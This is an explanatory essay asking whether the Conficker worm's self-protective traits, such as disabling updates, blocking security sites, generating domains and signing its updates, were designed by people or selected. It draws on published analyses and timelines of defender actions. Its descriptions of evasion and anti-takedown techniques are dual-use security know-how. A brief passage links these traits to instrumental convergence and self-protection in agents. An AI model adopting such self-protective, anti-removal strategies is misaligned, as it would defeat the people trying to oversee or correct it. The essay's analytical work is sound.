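# Designed versus selected self-protection in computer worms such as Conficker

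## Computer worms, and what it means for a trait to be designed or selected

Conficker is a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. It began infecting Microsoft Windows computers in November 2008. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Win32/Conficker worm* lists symptoms that the owner of an infected machine may notice: automatic updates have stopped, Windows Defender (Microsoft's own protective software) is off, security websites will not load and security tools will not run. The worm cuts the computer off from the updates that would remove it, but it has no mind and no representation of Microsoft, removal or itself.

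People surely wrote the first version of a worm. But once a program is copying itself on millions of machines while defenders delete it, its later traits need not all come from the original author. Many defences in biology were planned by nobody, and a bacterium that pumps out an antibiotic has no more of a mind than Conficker has. The origin of self-protection in malware (malicious software of any kind) should therefore be settled trait by trait, from evidence.

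### Worms, updates and takedowns

The United States government's glossary, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Worm*, defines a worm as a "self-replicating, self-propagating, self-contained program" that spreads through networks. A computer virus in the narrow sense attaches itself to a host program or document and runs when somebody opens the host. Under one definition in *virus*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, a virus inserts "a possibly changed copy of itself" into other programs. The possibility of change matters here because selection cannot happen if every copy is identical. Everyday usage is looser than the glossaries. Microsoft's page calls Conficker both a worm and a virus, and Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, classes it as a "blended threat" because it also travels through shared folders and removable drives.

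The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, says that Conficker's purpose was to create a botnet, a large set of infected machines that take instructions from whoever controls them. Self-protection in a botnet means both keeping each copy of the worm alive on its machine and keeping that copy linked to its controller. A copy that loses the link can still infect other computers, but nobody can direct or update it.

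Defenders try to keep a worm out of new machines and to remove it from infected ones. To keep it out, they use security patches, which software makers issue to correct flaws. NIST's *patch management* (2016) describes patches as usually the most effective remedy for a flaw. Microsoft published the patch for the flaw that Conficker exploits on 23 October 2008, about four weeks before the worm appeared, but many owners never installed it. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, as the Rendon Group reports. Antivirus programs remove the worm from infected machines. They recognise known malware by descriptions that their makers update as new variants appear. A worm that blocks updates interferes with both patching and removal.

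Infected machines usually find their controller through the domain name system, the internet's directory, which turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a machine. Controllers prefer names because they can point a name at a new machine when defenders shut down the old one. A takedown is any action by defenders that cuts infected machines off from their controllers. The Rendon Group describes a takedown in late 2008 of Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. Authorities took down its control servers at a facility called McColo, and the security firm FireEye then registered the names that the infected machines would try next. This worked for about two weeks, but FireEye could not pay for the registrations indefinitely, and the controllers regained their botnet.

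Conficker made this kind of takedown harder by changing the domain names it used. Its first variant, A, contained a domain generation algorithm, a routine that computed 250 new names each day from the date. The controllers could run the same routine, register one or two of the names and wait for infected machines to connect. Defenders who worked out the routine could also register the names first and point them at a sinkhole, a server that receives the machines' connections but gives them no instructions. A coalition of companies, researchers and domain registries, later called the Conficker Working Group, did this.

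### What natural selection requires

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of the conditions for selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population must differ from one another, the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. The population will change as long as all three conditions hold. They don't require genes, cells or even living things, and Lewontin pointed out that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including a cultural one. Selection also doesn't require competition for a scarce resource. If one of two strains of bacteria divides faster, their proportions will shift even when there is more broth than either can use.

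Lewontin's simplest example is a test-tube experiment with RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Occasional copying mistakes produced new molecules, some of which copied faster than the original. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows RNA copying. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute. With it, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. If the ingredients lasted an hour, the original would double fewer than 15 times and the mutant 30 times, so the ratio of mutants to originals would rise about 42,000-fold. Resistance to an inhibitor is a rudimentary form of self-protection, and in this experiment it spread among molecules.

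Philosophers of biology have since refined these conditions. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, compared several textbook versions and found problems in each. For example, fitness itself need not be heritable. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height runs in families, height will increase in the next generation even if tallness brings no advantage after that. Offspring also only have to resemble their parents more than they resemble random individuals, so they need not be close copies.

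In Godfrey-Smith's example of "culling", some individuals die of disease, others resist it, and nobody reproduces. The resistant type becomes more common, but Godfrey-Smith counts this as only part of natural selection because no new generation has appeared. An antivirus sweep that deletes the poorly defended copies of a worm is culling in this sense. For a defence to spread by selection, the surviving copies must go on to infect other machines.

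The other case concerns time. Suppose every individual splits in two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. Each leaves exactly two offspring, so a count of offspring shows no difference, and yet A soon swamps B. What matters is the factor λ by which a type multiplies each day, which solves

$$1=\sum_{x}\lambda^{-x}\,l(x)\,m(x)$$

where l(x) is the chance of surviving to age x and m(x) is the number of offspring produced at that age. For A the answer is 2 and for B it is the square root of 2. After ten days A has grown 1,024-fold and B 32-fold.

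The same equation shows how much a defence helps a self-copying program. Suppose each copy of a hypothetical worm infects one new machine a day until somebody removes it. If removal comes after one day, each copy only replaces itself, so λ is 1 and the population stays constant. If a defence delays removal to the end of the second day, λ rises to about 1.62 and the population grows more than a hundredfold in ten days. Even if the defence slowed the program and cut its daily infection rate by up to half, the population would not shrink. Longer survival is a large advantage to anything that copies itself at a steady rate, no matter who or what produced it.

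Conficker met the three conditions, though only in a minimal sense. Its variants differed, each copy of variant B was another B, and B spread further than A. By March 2009, Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran had traced A to 4.7 million internet addresses and B, released more than a month later, to 6.7 million (*An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, SRI International, 2009). Differences in copying success were therefore changing the mix of variants in the population. But those differences don't explain where B came from, and B was a rewritten program with new ways of spreading.

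Evolution over many generations also needs a supply of new variation, and worms seem to have little, because computers copy files almost perfectly. The ecologist Thomas Ray, who built one of the first systems in which programs did evolve, wrote that viruses and worms can replicate themselves "but fortunately, not" evolve. *Darwin inside the machines*, a 2008 conference paper, was slightly less absolute. It described malware with a built-in routine that rewrites its code with each copy to make it look different to antivirus programs, though the new copy does the same things as its parent. Spafford's *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* took seriously the question of whether malware is alive, but it does not need an answer here, because Lewontin's conditions apply to both living and non-living things.

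### Where changes come from, and what keeps them

Asking whether a trait was designed or selected combines two questions. The first is where changes come from. They may be blind, arising regardless of whether they will help, or directed, made by someone or something trying to solve a problem. The second is what determines which changed versions get copied. People may choose them, or it may depend only on how well each version copies itself, with nobody choosing.

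The answers can differ. Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random for natural selection to occur, because selection can act on variation that is already "directed" towards what is useful, although selection then explains less of the result. He also does not separate natural from artificial selection, a distinction he considers theoretically unimportant within biology. That seems right for a biologist tracking how a population changes, but the distinction matters when explaining the origin of a worm's defences, because it marks whether anyone wanted the trait.

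| | People choose which versions to copy (selection by people) | Copying success alone decides (unsupervised selection) |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes arise without regard to usefulness (blind variation)** | A computer alters candidate designs at random and keeps those that score best on an engineer's test | RNA strands copy in a test tube, and miscopied strands that copy faster take over |
| **Someone makes changes to solve a problem (directed variation)** | Engineers redesign a brake, and managers pick the prototype to manufacture | Boatbuilders alter hulls to ride out storms, storms sink the worse boats, and builders copy whatever is still afloat |

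The engineer's test in the upper left box is called a fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures, treats it as the digital counterpart of a breeder's judgment, since in both cases the changes are random but the selection reflects human goals. The paper contrasts this with open-ended digital evolution, where nobody sets such a goal and programs persist if they reproduce.

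From here on, a designed trait is one that belongs in the lower row, meaning that somebody made the change in order to get the effect. A trait that blind selection produced belongs in the upper right box. The upper left box is harder to classify, because people dispute whether that kind of breeding counts as design. Real malware can also pass through more than one box. A programmer who tries three versions in private and throws two away has selected among directed changes. Once the third is released on the internet, its success depends on how well it copies itself, and the same programmer may then read about what happened to it and write a fourth. Evidence that some variants outcompeted others in the wild is therefore compatible with design, and deciding whether a trait was designed requires evidence about the source of the changes.

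### Signs that separate design from blind selection

Blind variation carries no information about the future, what an opponent has said, or the contents of an unrelated program. Unsupervised selection keeps traits that help a worm copy itself now and discards traits that hinder copying, even if they would help later. A programmer has none of these limits, and the following signs should reveal the difference. But programmers can also make small, gradual, ordinary changes, so a trait that shows none of the signs may still have been designed.

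A large coordinated change with no working intermediates is a sign of design. If a defence needs three new parts, each useless alone, and each arises by chance in one copy in a million, all three will arise together in one copy in a million million million. A programmer can write all three at once. Conficker's daily list of domain names is a defence of this type, because it achieves nothing until someone outside the program computes the same names and registers one. The sign misleads when working intermediates existed but nobody caught them, which is plausible for malware because analysts see only the samples that reach them. It also misleads when the parts once had other uses. Feathers probably kept animals warm before any animal flew with them, and someone who knew only modern birds might think the wing appeared in a single step.

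A change in a worm is evidence of design if it counters an opponent's announced plan before the plan has had any effect, because selection has had nothing to respond to yet. Random copying errors do not become more frequent or more useful because of an announcement. Once the plan has taken effect, timing is weaker evidence, because selection can also act fast. Resistant bacteria, for example, can take over soon after a new antibiotic arrives if a few were already resistant. The dates can also mislead. Analysts first detect a variant some time after it was written, and they look harder just after an announcement. Records can also be inconsistent. Microsoft announced its partnership against Conficker on 12 February 2009, and the Rendon Group's history dates the detection of the variant B++ to 16 February in its text and 20 February in its table. When threats and announcements come every week,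 some matches will also be coincidence.

Blind selection is less likely to produce preparation for an event that has not yet happened, because selection can only reflect conditions that earlier copies met. Porras and colleagues found that the name-generating routine in Conficker A lay dormant until 26 November 2008 and the one in B until 1 January 2009. No ancestor of either program can have benefited from those dates. Selection can, however, produce what looks like foresight when an event recurs. Many trees drop their leaves before the frost because winters killed or weakened the ancestors that did not. A one-off calendar date is therefore much better evidence of design than readiness for something that happens regularly. Apparent preparation can also be luck, when a feature that came about for one reason happens to defeat a countermeasure that nobody had thought of at the time.

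A programmer can also take parts from unrelated sources, whereas a lineage that changes only by copying errors must build on what its ancestors had. Conficker B included MD6, a method of computing a digital fingerprint of a file. According to the Rendon Group, MD6's inventors had published it barely two months earlier, and no error in copying variant A would produce it. But borrowing can also happen without a designer. Bacteria pick up genes from distant species, and two viruses on one computer can infect the same file and spread together. Telling the two kinds of borrowing apart requires checking whether the borrowed part arrived in working order and connected to the rest of the program, and whether that program and the part's source were ever on the same machine.

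People who build software often leave traces of testing, such as version numbers, debugging tools, and half-finished features that a later variant completes or drops. When Conficker A contacted a server, its request always included the number 7, which Conficker B dropped. Porras and colleagues speculated that this was a version number, but it may equally have been a setting that never needed changing. Such evidence is usually weak because an analyst has to guess what the code was for. Genomes also contain many leftovers, in the form of broken genes, but these are relics of past use and not evidence of testing. A programmer who copies somebody else's code will copy its traces too, and one who expects investigators may plant false ones. At best, signs of testing show that a person worked on the program, not that the person devised any particular defence in it.

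The last group of traits reduces the program's own spread. Unsupervised selection removes such traits, so a limit that looks deliberate suggests that someone had an aim besides copying. Conficker A shut itself down on computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout, and some analysts took this to mean that its author wanted to avoid breaking local law. Variant E contained an instruction to delete itself on 3 May 2009. But a limit can also be a mistake. *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, by Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran, reports that a fault in Conficker's random number generator left two of the 32 binary digits of every target address fixed, which put at least three quarters of all internet addresses out of its reach. This restricted the worm far more than the keyboard check did, and apparently nobody intended it. Other limits may help a program spread. A parasite that leaves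 its host able to move around may infect more new hosts than one that kills quickly, and a worm that uses little of a computer's capacity, as Conficker did, is less likely to attract the owner's attention. A limit therefore counts as evidence of design only if it reduces copying over the long run and looks deliberate.

These signs bear on agentless convergence, the broader claim that unrelated mindless systems come to have the same self-protective traits without any agent choosing them. It is the counterpart of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with different final goals tend to adopt the same means, including self-protection.

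## How Conficker protects itself: evidence from its code

Applying these signs to Conficker requires an inventory of its defences, and the worm's authors had made its code hard to read.

### How analysts read the program

Conficker travels as a packed file, a scrambled program that restores itself only when it runs. Porras and colleagues at the research institute SRI International stripped a standard layer of packing from variants A and B and found a second layer underneath. They then let the worm run on a test machine, copied its unpacked code out of memory and rebuilt a complete program from the copy. They could then read the program's instructions without running them, a method called static analysis. They also compared snapshots of a test machine before and after infection with A, and recorded its network traffic for eight hours. Lookups of internet names peaked every three hours, as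 they had predicted from reading the code.

Variant C was harder to analyze. *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) reports that it came to light in March 2009, when a member of the Conficker Working Group found that a test machine infected with B had received a new program file. C's developers had cut its newest code into fragments, scattered them through the file and joined them with jumps. They had also removed the names of the Windows functions that this code uses. *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) describes how the researchers undid this. For each of 88 unnamed functions, they worked out the number and types of its inputs and looked for a match in a database of more than 50,000 Windows functions. They then moved the fragments back into order.

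Fitzgibbon and Wood (2009) analysed the same variant in *Conficker.C*, a report for the security firm Sophos. Leder and Werner (2009) compared A, B and C in *Know Your Enemy*, a paper from the volunteer Honeynet Project. The main findings therefore don't depend on one team's interpretation of machine code. The scrambling is itself a defence, and Fitzgibbon and Wood found another in C. If the program appears to be running on a simulated computer, which analysts often use, it pauses indefinitely.

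### Defences on the infected machine

The SRI reports indicate that variant A of Conficker hid from security tools but did not disable them or block updates. Descriptions of Conficker as a single program, such as Microsoft's list of symptoms, give the impression that it always did both. When Porras and colleagues compared their snapshots of a machine infected with A, they found a copy of the worm that had a random file name, carried the date stamp of a genuine Windows file and did not appear in the list of running services. Among the differences they list between A and B are B's attempt to disable the machine's security software and its changes to a number of Windows functions, which the later variants use to block websites.

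*Confounded Conficker* (Tiu, 2009), an analysis by a Microsoft employee, lists six Windows services that variant B switches off. Four are automatic updates, the background downloads those updates rely on, Windows Defender, and the Security Center, which would otherwise warn the owner that something was wrong. The other two send error reports to Microsoft. Variant B also intercepts the machine's lookups of internet names. If a name contains any of 52 strings, such as "sophos", "symantec" or "windowsupdate", or begins with one of seven others, the lookup fails as if the site had not answered in time.

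B also protects its own file by withdrawing permission to read or change it and keeping it locked while the worm runs. It restricts access to its start-up entry in the registry, the database in which Windows stores its settings, and creates a simpler entry if the first attempt fails. *The Downadup Codex* (2009), a collection of analyses by Chien, Fitzgerald, Leung and colleagues at the security firm Symantec, describes a test of the file lock (Downadup is Symantec's name for Conficker). Leung infected a machine with B and scanned it with a 2006 version of Symantec's antivirus program, which reported that it could not open the file. The worm had moved its code into a legitimate Windows process, which held the lock even though the service that B had installed appeared to have stopped. Once Leung released the lock by hand, the scan worked.

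Sources disagree about when Conficker began to shut down security programs that were already running. Porras and colleagues found that B shuts down a fixed set of antivirus products, but *The Downadup Codex* describes this ability as new in C, and Tiu does not mention it in B. The finding by Porras and colleagues probably deserves more weight, because an analyst is more likely to overlook a feature than to find one that isn't there. The teams may also have examined different samples of B.

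In C, Fitzgibbon and Wood found the same six services on the list and a stronger lock on the registry entry, which even an administrator could not open or delete. C also disables safe mode, a stripped-down way of starting Windows for repairs. It continuously monitors running programs and closes any whose name contains a blacklisted string. The blacklist covers Conficker removal tools and, according to SC Magazine's *Conficker worm variant kills security processes*, tools that analysts use to monitor network traffic. In the same article, Coogan, a Symantec researcher, suggests that Conficker's authors now cared more about keeping the machines they had than about infecting new ones.

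| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hides its file** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Stops update and security services** | Not found by SRI | Six services | Six services, and disables safe mode |
| **Ends running security programs** | No | Yes, according to SRI | Yes |
| **Blocks security websites** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Names generated per day** | 250, with 5 endings | 250, with 8 endings | 50,000, with 110 endings |
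| **Length of the key that checks updates** | 1,024 binary digits | About 4,096 | About 4,096 |
| **Dedicated peer-to-peer network** | No | No | Yes |

All three variants also guard the Windows flaw that Conficker exploits. Leder and Werner showed that the worm installs a filter that rejects incoming requests resembling attacks. Analysts at first described this as patching the flaw, but the filter leaves the flaw in place and keeps rival malware out only while Conficker is running.

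The filter also lets one infected machine update another. When it recognises the attack code of another Conficker machine, it fetches the program that machine offers instead of simply rejecting the request. The variant B++ widened this route to accept any program that carried the digital signature of Conficker's authors, and added a second route for the same purpose. Otherwise it was nearly identical to B. Porras and colleagues found that B++ altered only three of B's 297 subroutines and added about 39 new ones.

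Analysts disagree about which Conficker variants had the backdoor. Porras and colleagues describe it in both A and B, while Leder and Werner found it only in B. SRI International's *Conficker Diary* (2009) adds that the earliest version of B may have lacked it.

The filter also helps defenders detect infected machines over a network. It answers certain harmless requests with an error code that a healthy machine would not send, and Leder and Werner built a scanner that checks for this code.

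### How infected machines find their controllers

Variant A's domain generation algorithm gets the date from one of six popular websites, because the computer's own clock may be wrong. The date sets the starting point of a pseudorandom number generator. The same date always gives the same sequence, so every machine with A produces the same 250 names each day. Each name is a string of random letters followed by .com, .net, .org, .info or .biz. Porras and colleagues found that B added .ws, .cn and .cc and changed several constants in the formula, so that its daily list did not overlap with A's. Machines with A work through their list every three hours, and those with B every two.

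Variant C, which Microsoft calls variant D, began generating 50,000 domain names a day across 110 top-level domains (the endings of internet names) on 1 April 2009, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009). Leder and Werner note that C's names are as short as four letters, and they calculated that 150 to 200 of them a day would match names already in use. Defenders could not simply take those names from their owners.

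Fitzgibbon and Wood found that each machine picks 500 of the 50,000 domain names at random and tries each once a day, so different machines try different sets. Leder and Werner found the same. This also made C less conspicuous than B, which tried each of its 250 names twelve times a day, for a total of 3,000 daily lookups compared with C's 500.

Suppose that a controller registers k of the day's names and that defenders have not blocked them. The chance that a given machine's 500 names include at least one of the k is

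$$P(k)=1-\frac{\binom{50000-k}{500}}{\binom{50000}{500}}\approx 1-0.99^{k}$$

A controller who registers one name has exactly a 1% chance of reaching a given machine that day, and one who registers ten has about a 9.6% chance. Of a million infected machines, the controller would reach about 10,000 on the first day with one name, or about 96,000 with ten. A controller who registered one new name every day would reach half of the machines in 69 days, or in a week with ten new names a day.

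Suppose each name costs $10. The controller spends $10 or $100 a day, while defenders would spend $500,000 a day, or more than $180 million a year, to register all the names. Blocking 99% of them would not help much, because 500 would remain and the controller would need only one. Registering all of variant B's names would have cost $2,500 a day. The change to 50,000 names therefore made a complete block 200 times as expensive, but it also made the infected machines harder for the controllers to reach. One name was enough to reach every working B machine in a day, whereas reaching 90% of C machines in a day would take about 230 names.

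Defenders could avoid most of the registration fees because the registries that run the top-level domains can block names themselves. The difficulty was getting all the registries to cooperate. According to Piscitello, the defenders contacted the registries for more than 100 top-level domains around the world. Symantec called registering all of C's names every day "practically infeasible". The news report *Conficker* put the number of blocked names at 300,000 and cited a representative of the registry company Afilias who expected the figure to pass a million within the year. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) records that even when the daily lists held only 250 names, the controllers registered some before the defenders did.

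### Why nobody else could send updates

Registering one of the day's names is not enough to take over the botnet, because Conficker accepts an update only if it carries a valid digital signature. Porras and colleagues reconstructed the procedure. The authors compute a digest M of the update, a number that would change if anyone altered the file. They then use a secret number d to turn M into a signature S:

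$$S=M^{d}\bmod N$$

Here "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Each copy of the worm contains N and a public number e, and uses them to recover the digest:

$$M=S^{e}\bmod N$$

The worm unscrambles the update using M as the password, computes the digest of the result and discards the file if the two digests differ. Only someone who knows d can produce a signature that passes this test, and nobody had a practical way to work out d from N and e. Leder and Werner judged that attacking the check was too hard, if not impossible, and turned to other methods. Defenders could count the machines that connected to their sinkholes but could not send those machines a program to remove the worm.

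Conficker's signature check suggests that the worm's defences served an aim besides copying. Hostile updates threaten a worm's survival, so rejecting them could help it spread. But a worm that accepted no updates would be simpler and just as safe from hostile ones, so the check is an improvement only if updates from one particular party are worth having. Such updates might help the worm spread by bringing better ways of copying, but variant C, which reached machines as an update to B, had no means of infecting new machines.

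C also has a peer-to-peer network, in which infected machines pass files to one another without a central server. Many such networks start from a list of known members, which defenders could seize. C's machines need no list, because each one calculates which ports to listen on from its internet address and the current week, and any other copy can do the same calculation. When two machines connect, they compare the version numbers of their latest files, and the one with the older file receives the newer. Porras and colleagues found that this channel has its own signing keys, and that a machine stops looking up domain names while it holds a current file to share. Blocking domain names does not stop files spreading this way, and SRI knew of no comparable way to interfere with the peer-to-peer network. Controllers who reached only a few thousand machines could rely on those machines to pass a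 file to the rest.

### Traits that limited its spread

Variant A also avoided Ukraine by skipping internet addresses that a location database listed as Ukrainian. B had neither this check nor the keyboard check. The checks show that somebody wanted to leave Ukraine out, but how many infections they prevented is unclear. In the census by Porras and colleagues, Ukraine accounted for 0.7% of the addresses where they saw A and 3.8% of those where they saw B, which they took as a sign that the checks had protected some Ukrainian and Russian machines. Their figures for neighbouring countries weaken this inference. The number of infected addresses rose about sevenfold from A to B in Ukraine, but 22-fold in Moldova (from 700 to 15,563) and 32-fold in Belarus (from 43 to 1,356), even though the checks they describe were only for Ukraine. B had new ways of spreading, which may explain much of the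 rise in all three countries.

A much greater limit is that C does not spread. Its authors removed the routines that A and B used to infect new machines, according to both *The Downadup Codex* and Fitzgibbon and Wood. In the growth equation given earlier, this sets the number of offspring, m(x), to zero at every age. Unsupervised selection cannot favour a program that makes no copies, however well it defends itself.

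Worker ants, like C, rarely reproduce, but they evolved because they help a queen who carries many of the same genes and does reproduce. C does nothing comparable for B, the variant that did spread. Leder and Werner found that C deletes B from a machine before installing itself, and its peer-to-peer network serves only other copies of C. C's defences preserved a set of machines for its controllers to use but reduced the worm's own spread.

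Variant E, which appeared on 8 April 2009, did spread, but it contained an instruction to delete itself on 3 May. *The Downadup Codex* calls this bizarre, but suggests that E's most likely purpose was to find machines that still had B and update them through the route that B's filter left open. A program with one job might reasonably have an end date, especially if its search for machines was likely to attract attention. Any copy of E that obeyed the instruction could spread for at most 25 days, so unsupervised selection would favour copies in which the instruction was broken.

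### What the code shows about design

The signature check is the clearest example of a part that could not have arisen through copying errors. It works only if the N inside the worm matches a d that somebody keeps elsewhere. An error that changed N would leave a copy that rejected every update, including those from its own controllers. Between A and B, N changed completely and became four times as long, yet the controllers could still sign updates for B, since C reached B machines as a signed update. Whoever replaced N must have generated the matching d at the same time.

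The list of blocked websites is a harder case because it could have grown one entry at a time. A worm that blocks Sophos gains something even if it doesn't block Symantec, so selection could keep each useful entry as it appeared. But useful entries would be rare, since six random letters spell "sophos" about once in 309 million attempts, and many of the names on the list are longer. SRI found no website blocking in A, whereas B has 52 strings and seven prefixes, all apparently aimed at security companies, forums and subjects. Blind variation would have had to produce them all within a few weeks, in files that computers copy almost perfectly. Analysts might have missed intermediate versions, but there would have had to be dozens of them.

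Parts of Conficker come from unrelated sources. Leder and Werner matched Conficker A's method of computing digests, and a checksum it uses elsewhere, to OpenSSL, a free encryption library. *The Downadup Codex* reports that the attack code borrows from Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing security. OpenSSL's code and Conficker's could have come together by chance, since OpenSSL is common enough that both must often have been on the same computer. But an accidental merger would also have had to connect the borrowed code to the right inputs and use its output, as Conficker's update check does.

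Some mistakes in the code also point to programmers. To prevent two copies from running at once, each copy sets a marker in the machine's memory and exits if the marker is already there. A and B should have produced the same marker from the computer's name, but in B somebody had replaced the OpenSSL checksum with a shorter routine that gives different results, so A and B could run side by side. Leder and Werner suspect the developers never compared the two. A copying error would be more likely to damage the old routine than to replace it with a different one that does almost the same job.

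SRI's server may also have recorded a test of Conficker. On 27 December 2008, two days before Tiu's date for the first sighting of B, the server received two requests in B's format, one of them from Kiev, at an address that only A's routine generates. A machine infected with A cannot produce B's format, and B was programmed not to contact any of its domain names before 1 January. Porras and colleagues concluded that somebody had either written the requests by hand or run a test program that combined features of both variants.

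It is much harder to tell from the code who did the work. Porras and colleagues at SRI found enough overlap between A and B to conclude that B derives from A, but they point out that the same person did not necessarily write both. They also suspect that different programmers wrote C's peer-to-peer module, because it is in a different programming language from the rest and its style is less sophisticated. The code also cannot show whether the programmers invented a defence or took the idea from older malware.

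The reasons for a defence are even harder to recover from the code. Tiu writes that B's authors had noticed how well Microsoft's removal tool worked against other malware, and Symantec describes C's 50,000 names as a direct response to the Working Group. Both claims are plausible, but the code contains only the defence, and establishing what prompted it requires dates. Sometimes it is unclear whether a feature is a defence at all. B's attack code includes an instruction that malware often uses to detect simulated computers, but ignores the result. Leder and Werner suggest that the programmer may have forgotten to check the result, or added the instruction because a popular analysis tool could not process it.

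## How Conficker changed as defenders acted: evidence from dates and investigations

Conficker's five variants appeared within five months, while Microsoft, security researchers and internet domain registries were trying to stop the worm. Most dates in the table come from the Rendon Group's history, and the date for C comes from Porras and colleagues. Each date is the day somebody first caught the variant or saw it spreading, so its authors must have finished it earlier.

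| Date | Defenders | Conficker |
|---|---|---|
| **23 October 2008** | Microsoft publishes the patch | |
| **21 November** | | Variant A appears |
| **22–26 November** | Microsoft urges customers to patch at once | A begins looking up its daily domain names |
| **December** | Researchers register some of A's names | |
| **27–29 December** | | Two odd requests reach SRI's server, then variant B appears |
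| **11 January 2009** | Microsoft's removal tool begins to clean Conficker | |
| **28 January–4 February** | A mailing list and a meeting in Atlanta bring the defenders together, and SRI publishes its analysis of A and B | |
| **12 February** | Microsoft announces the coalition and a $250,000 reward | |
| **16 February** | | B++ reaches SRI |
| **4 March** | | C begins to replace B on infected machines |
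| **8 March** | SRI publishes its analysis of C | |
| **10 and 17 March** | Defenders miss two domain names | More machines change to C |
| **March** | ICANN contacts more than 100 registries | |
| **1 April** | Registries around the world block C's names | C begins generating 50,000 names a day |
| **7–8 April** | | Variant E appears |
| **3 May** | | E deletes itself |

Piscitello instead dates C to 20 February, probably because Microsoft used the letter C for the variant that SRI called B++, which the Rendon Group's table dates to that day. Using this date would shorten the time C's authors had to react to the coalition from 20 days to eight.

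### The change from A to B

Criminals could attack the Windows flaw before Microsoft had a patch for it. Porras and colleagues cite a report that Chinese hackers were selling an exploit for $37.80, and the Rendon Group mentions that another piece of malware, Gimmiv, infected a South Korean computer through the same flaw on 20 August 2008. Microsoft released the patch without waiting for its usual monthly date, and Conficker appeared four weeks later. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour were probing SRI's monitoring network, hardly more than the usual background of older malware. By nine the next morning, the figure had risen to 115,000 an hour.

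Variant A downloaded a database from a commercial website to find out which country an internet address belonged to, which it used both to skip Ukraine and to prepare its attacks. According to the Rendon Group, security researchers soon shut off access to the file, which may have slowed the worm. Variant B carried its own copy, compressed and encrypted. A copying error would not put a working database into a program and also make the program read it from there. The order of events alone would fit selection, since any copy of A that could manage without the download would have had an advantage.

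B also seems to have included a defence against a threat that Conficker had not yet met. Tiu thought its authors had Microsoft's removal tool in mind because of the tool's success against other malware. B switched off automatic updates, and computers that were not updated would not receive the tool. When B appeared on 29 December, the tool could not yet remove Conficker. Microsoft added that ability on 11 January, so no ancestor of B can have survived by keeping the tool away.

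The dates are therefore evidence against blind selection, but they don't show what the motive was. The Rendon Group points out that earlier malware had already used Conficker's methods of countering security measures. B's developers may have copied a standard precaution without thinking about this tool in particular.

### How the defenders organised

At first, researchers bought Conficker's domain names themselves. By January 2009 the security firm Support Intelligence was using its own money to register 500 names a day, as many as variants A and B generated together. According to CircleID, this cost thousands of dollars a day and would have cost more if a new variant had used a different list. On 28 January the firm asked for help from ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names. Neustar, which runs .biz, asked ICANN to waive its registration fees for security reasons. ICANN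 had never received such a request, and it agreed.

People who discussed Conficker at a conference on threats to the domain name system, held in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February, became the core of the Conficker Working Group. Three companies ran all five domain endings that A used, so a handful of people could arrange to block most of the names. The Chinese authorities, whose .cn ending was on B's list, agreed to help soon after a public holiday. By 12 February, when Microsoft announced the coalition and the reward, the group had registered every Conficker name for the next ten days.

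The group had no formal sponsor. Many members had other full-time jobs and worked on Conficker at night and at weekends. Each day somebody had to generate the lists, send them to the registries and check the names that already had owners. Occasionally the group took down a legitimate website by mistake and had to restore it.

### Whether B++ and C were countermoves

B++ reached SRI four days after the announcement. It mainly added a way for the controllers to send updates without using domain names, which an author would want once those names were blocked. The Rendon Group describes it as apparently a direct challenge to the coalition. Porras and colleagues more cautiously suggested that it might be a response to the blocking, or that the worm's authors may simply have wanted a more efficient way to deliver updates.

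The caution was justified, because four days is a short time to write some 39 new subroutines, test them and release the result. Conficker's authors could have started earlier, since they would have noticed researchers taking the worm's domain names well before Microsoft announced anything. B++ may even be older than the coalition. In January, Eric Chien of Symantec had described a variant of B that could receive programs through the worm's filter on the Windows flaw. In its diary for 3 March, SRI International acknowledged that Chien might have been looking at the original B, at B++ or at some third version. If it was B++, the variant was circulating about three weeks before the announcement that supposedly prompted it.

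The case for C is much stronger. Porras and colleagues called it "a direct retort" to the "Conficker Cabal", the press's nickname for the coalition, because the coalition had just blocked all the names that A and B would use. The jump from eight endings to 110 probably did more damage than the jump to 50,000 names a day. The registries had learned to automate their blocking, so a longer list of .com and .biz names would have meant extra work for the same few companies. But most of the new endings belonged to individual countries, each with its own registry and laws.

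This redesign made sense only if somebody was blocking domain names, because it also made infected machines harder for their own controllers to reach. The worm's authors accepted that drawback to get a list that was harder to block. Selection could in principle favour the same trade-off once blocking had begun. But C's new routine did not run until 1 April, four weeks after C began to spread, so it cannot have helped any copy of C to survive or multiply before then.

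The four-week delay also helped the defenders. SRI published its analysis on 8 March, which left 24 days to recruit the new registries. ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency with all the country registries, and it had to use whatever contact details it had. Most registries cooperated, but some wanted a court order, one accused ICANN of threatening it, and a few replied that blocking the names would break domestic rules. Piscitello thought Conficker's authors were unwise to write the date into the program, where analysts were bound to find it. In March, Microsoft (2009) told its customers that the Working Group was already acting against the variant.

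Meanwhile the controllers were still trying to reach machines with A and B. On 10 and 17 March the defenders failed to register two names they should have taken, and more machines changed to C. For a missed name to cause this, somebody had to find that it was free, register it and use it to serve a signed copy of C before the day's list expired. A script could have done the searching, but somebody outside the worm had to run it. On 19 March a member of the Working Group wrote to the others, "We've lost the battle from a/b to c". But by later counts, millions of computers stayed with A or B, while nearly a million changed to C.

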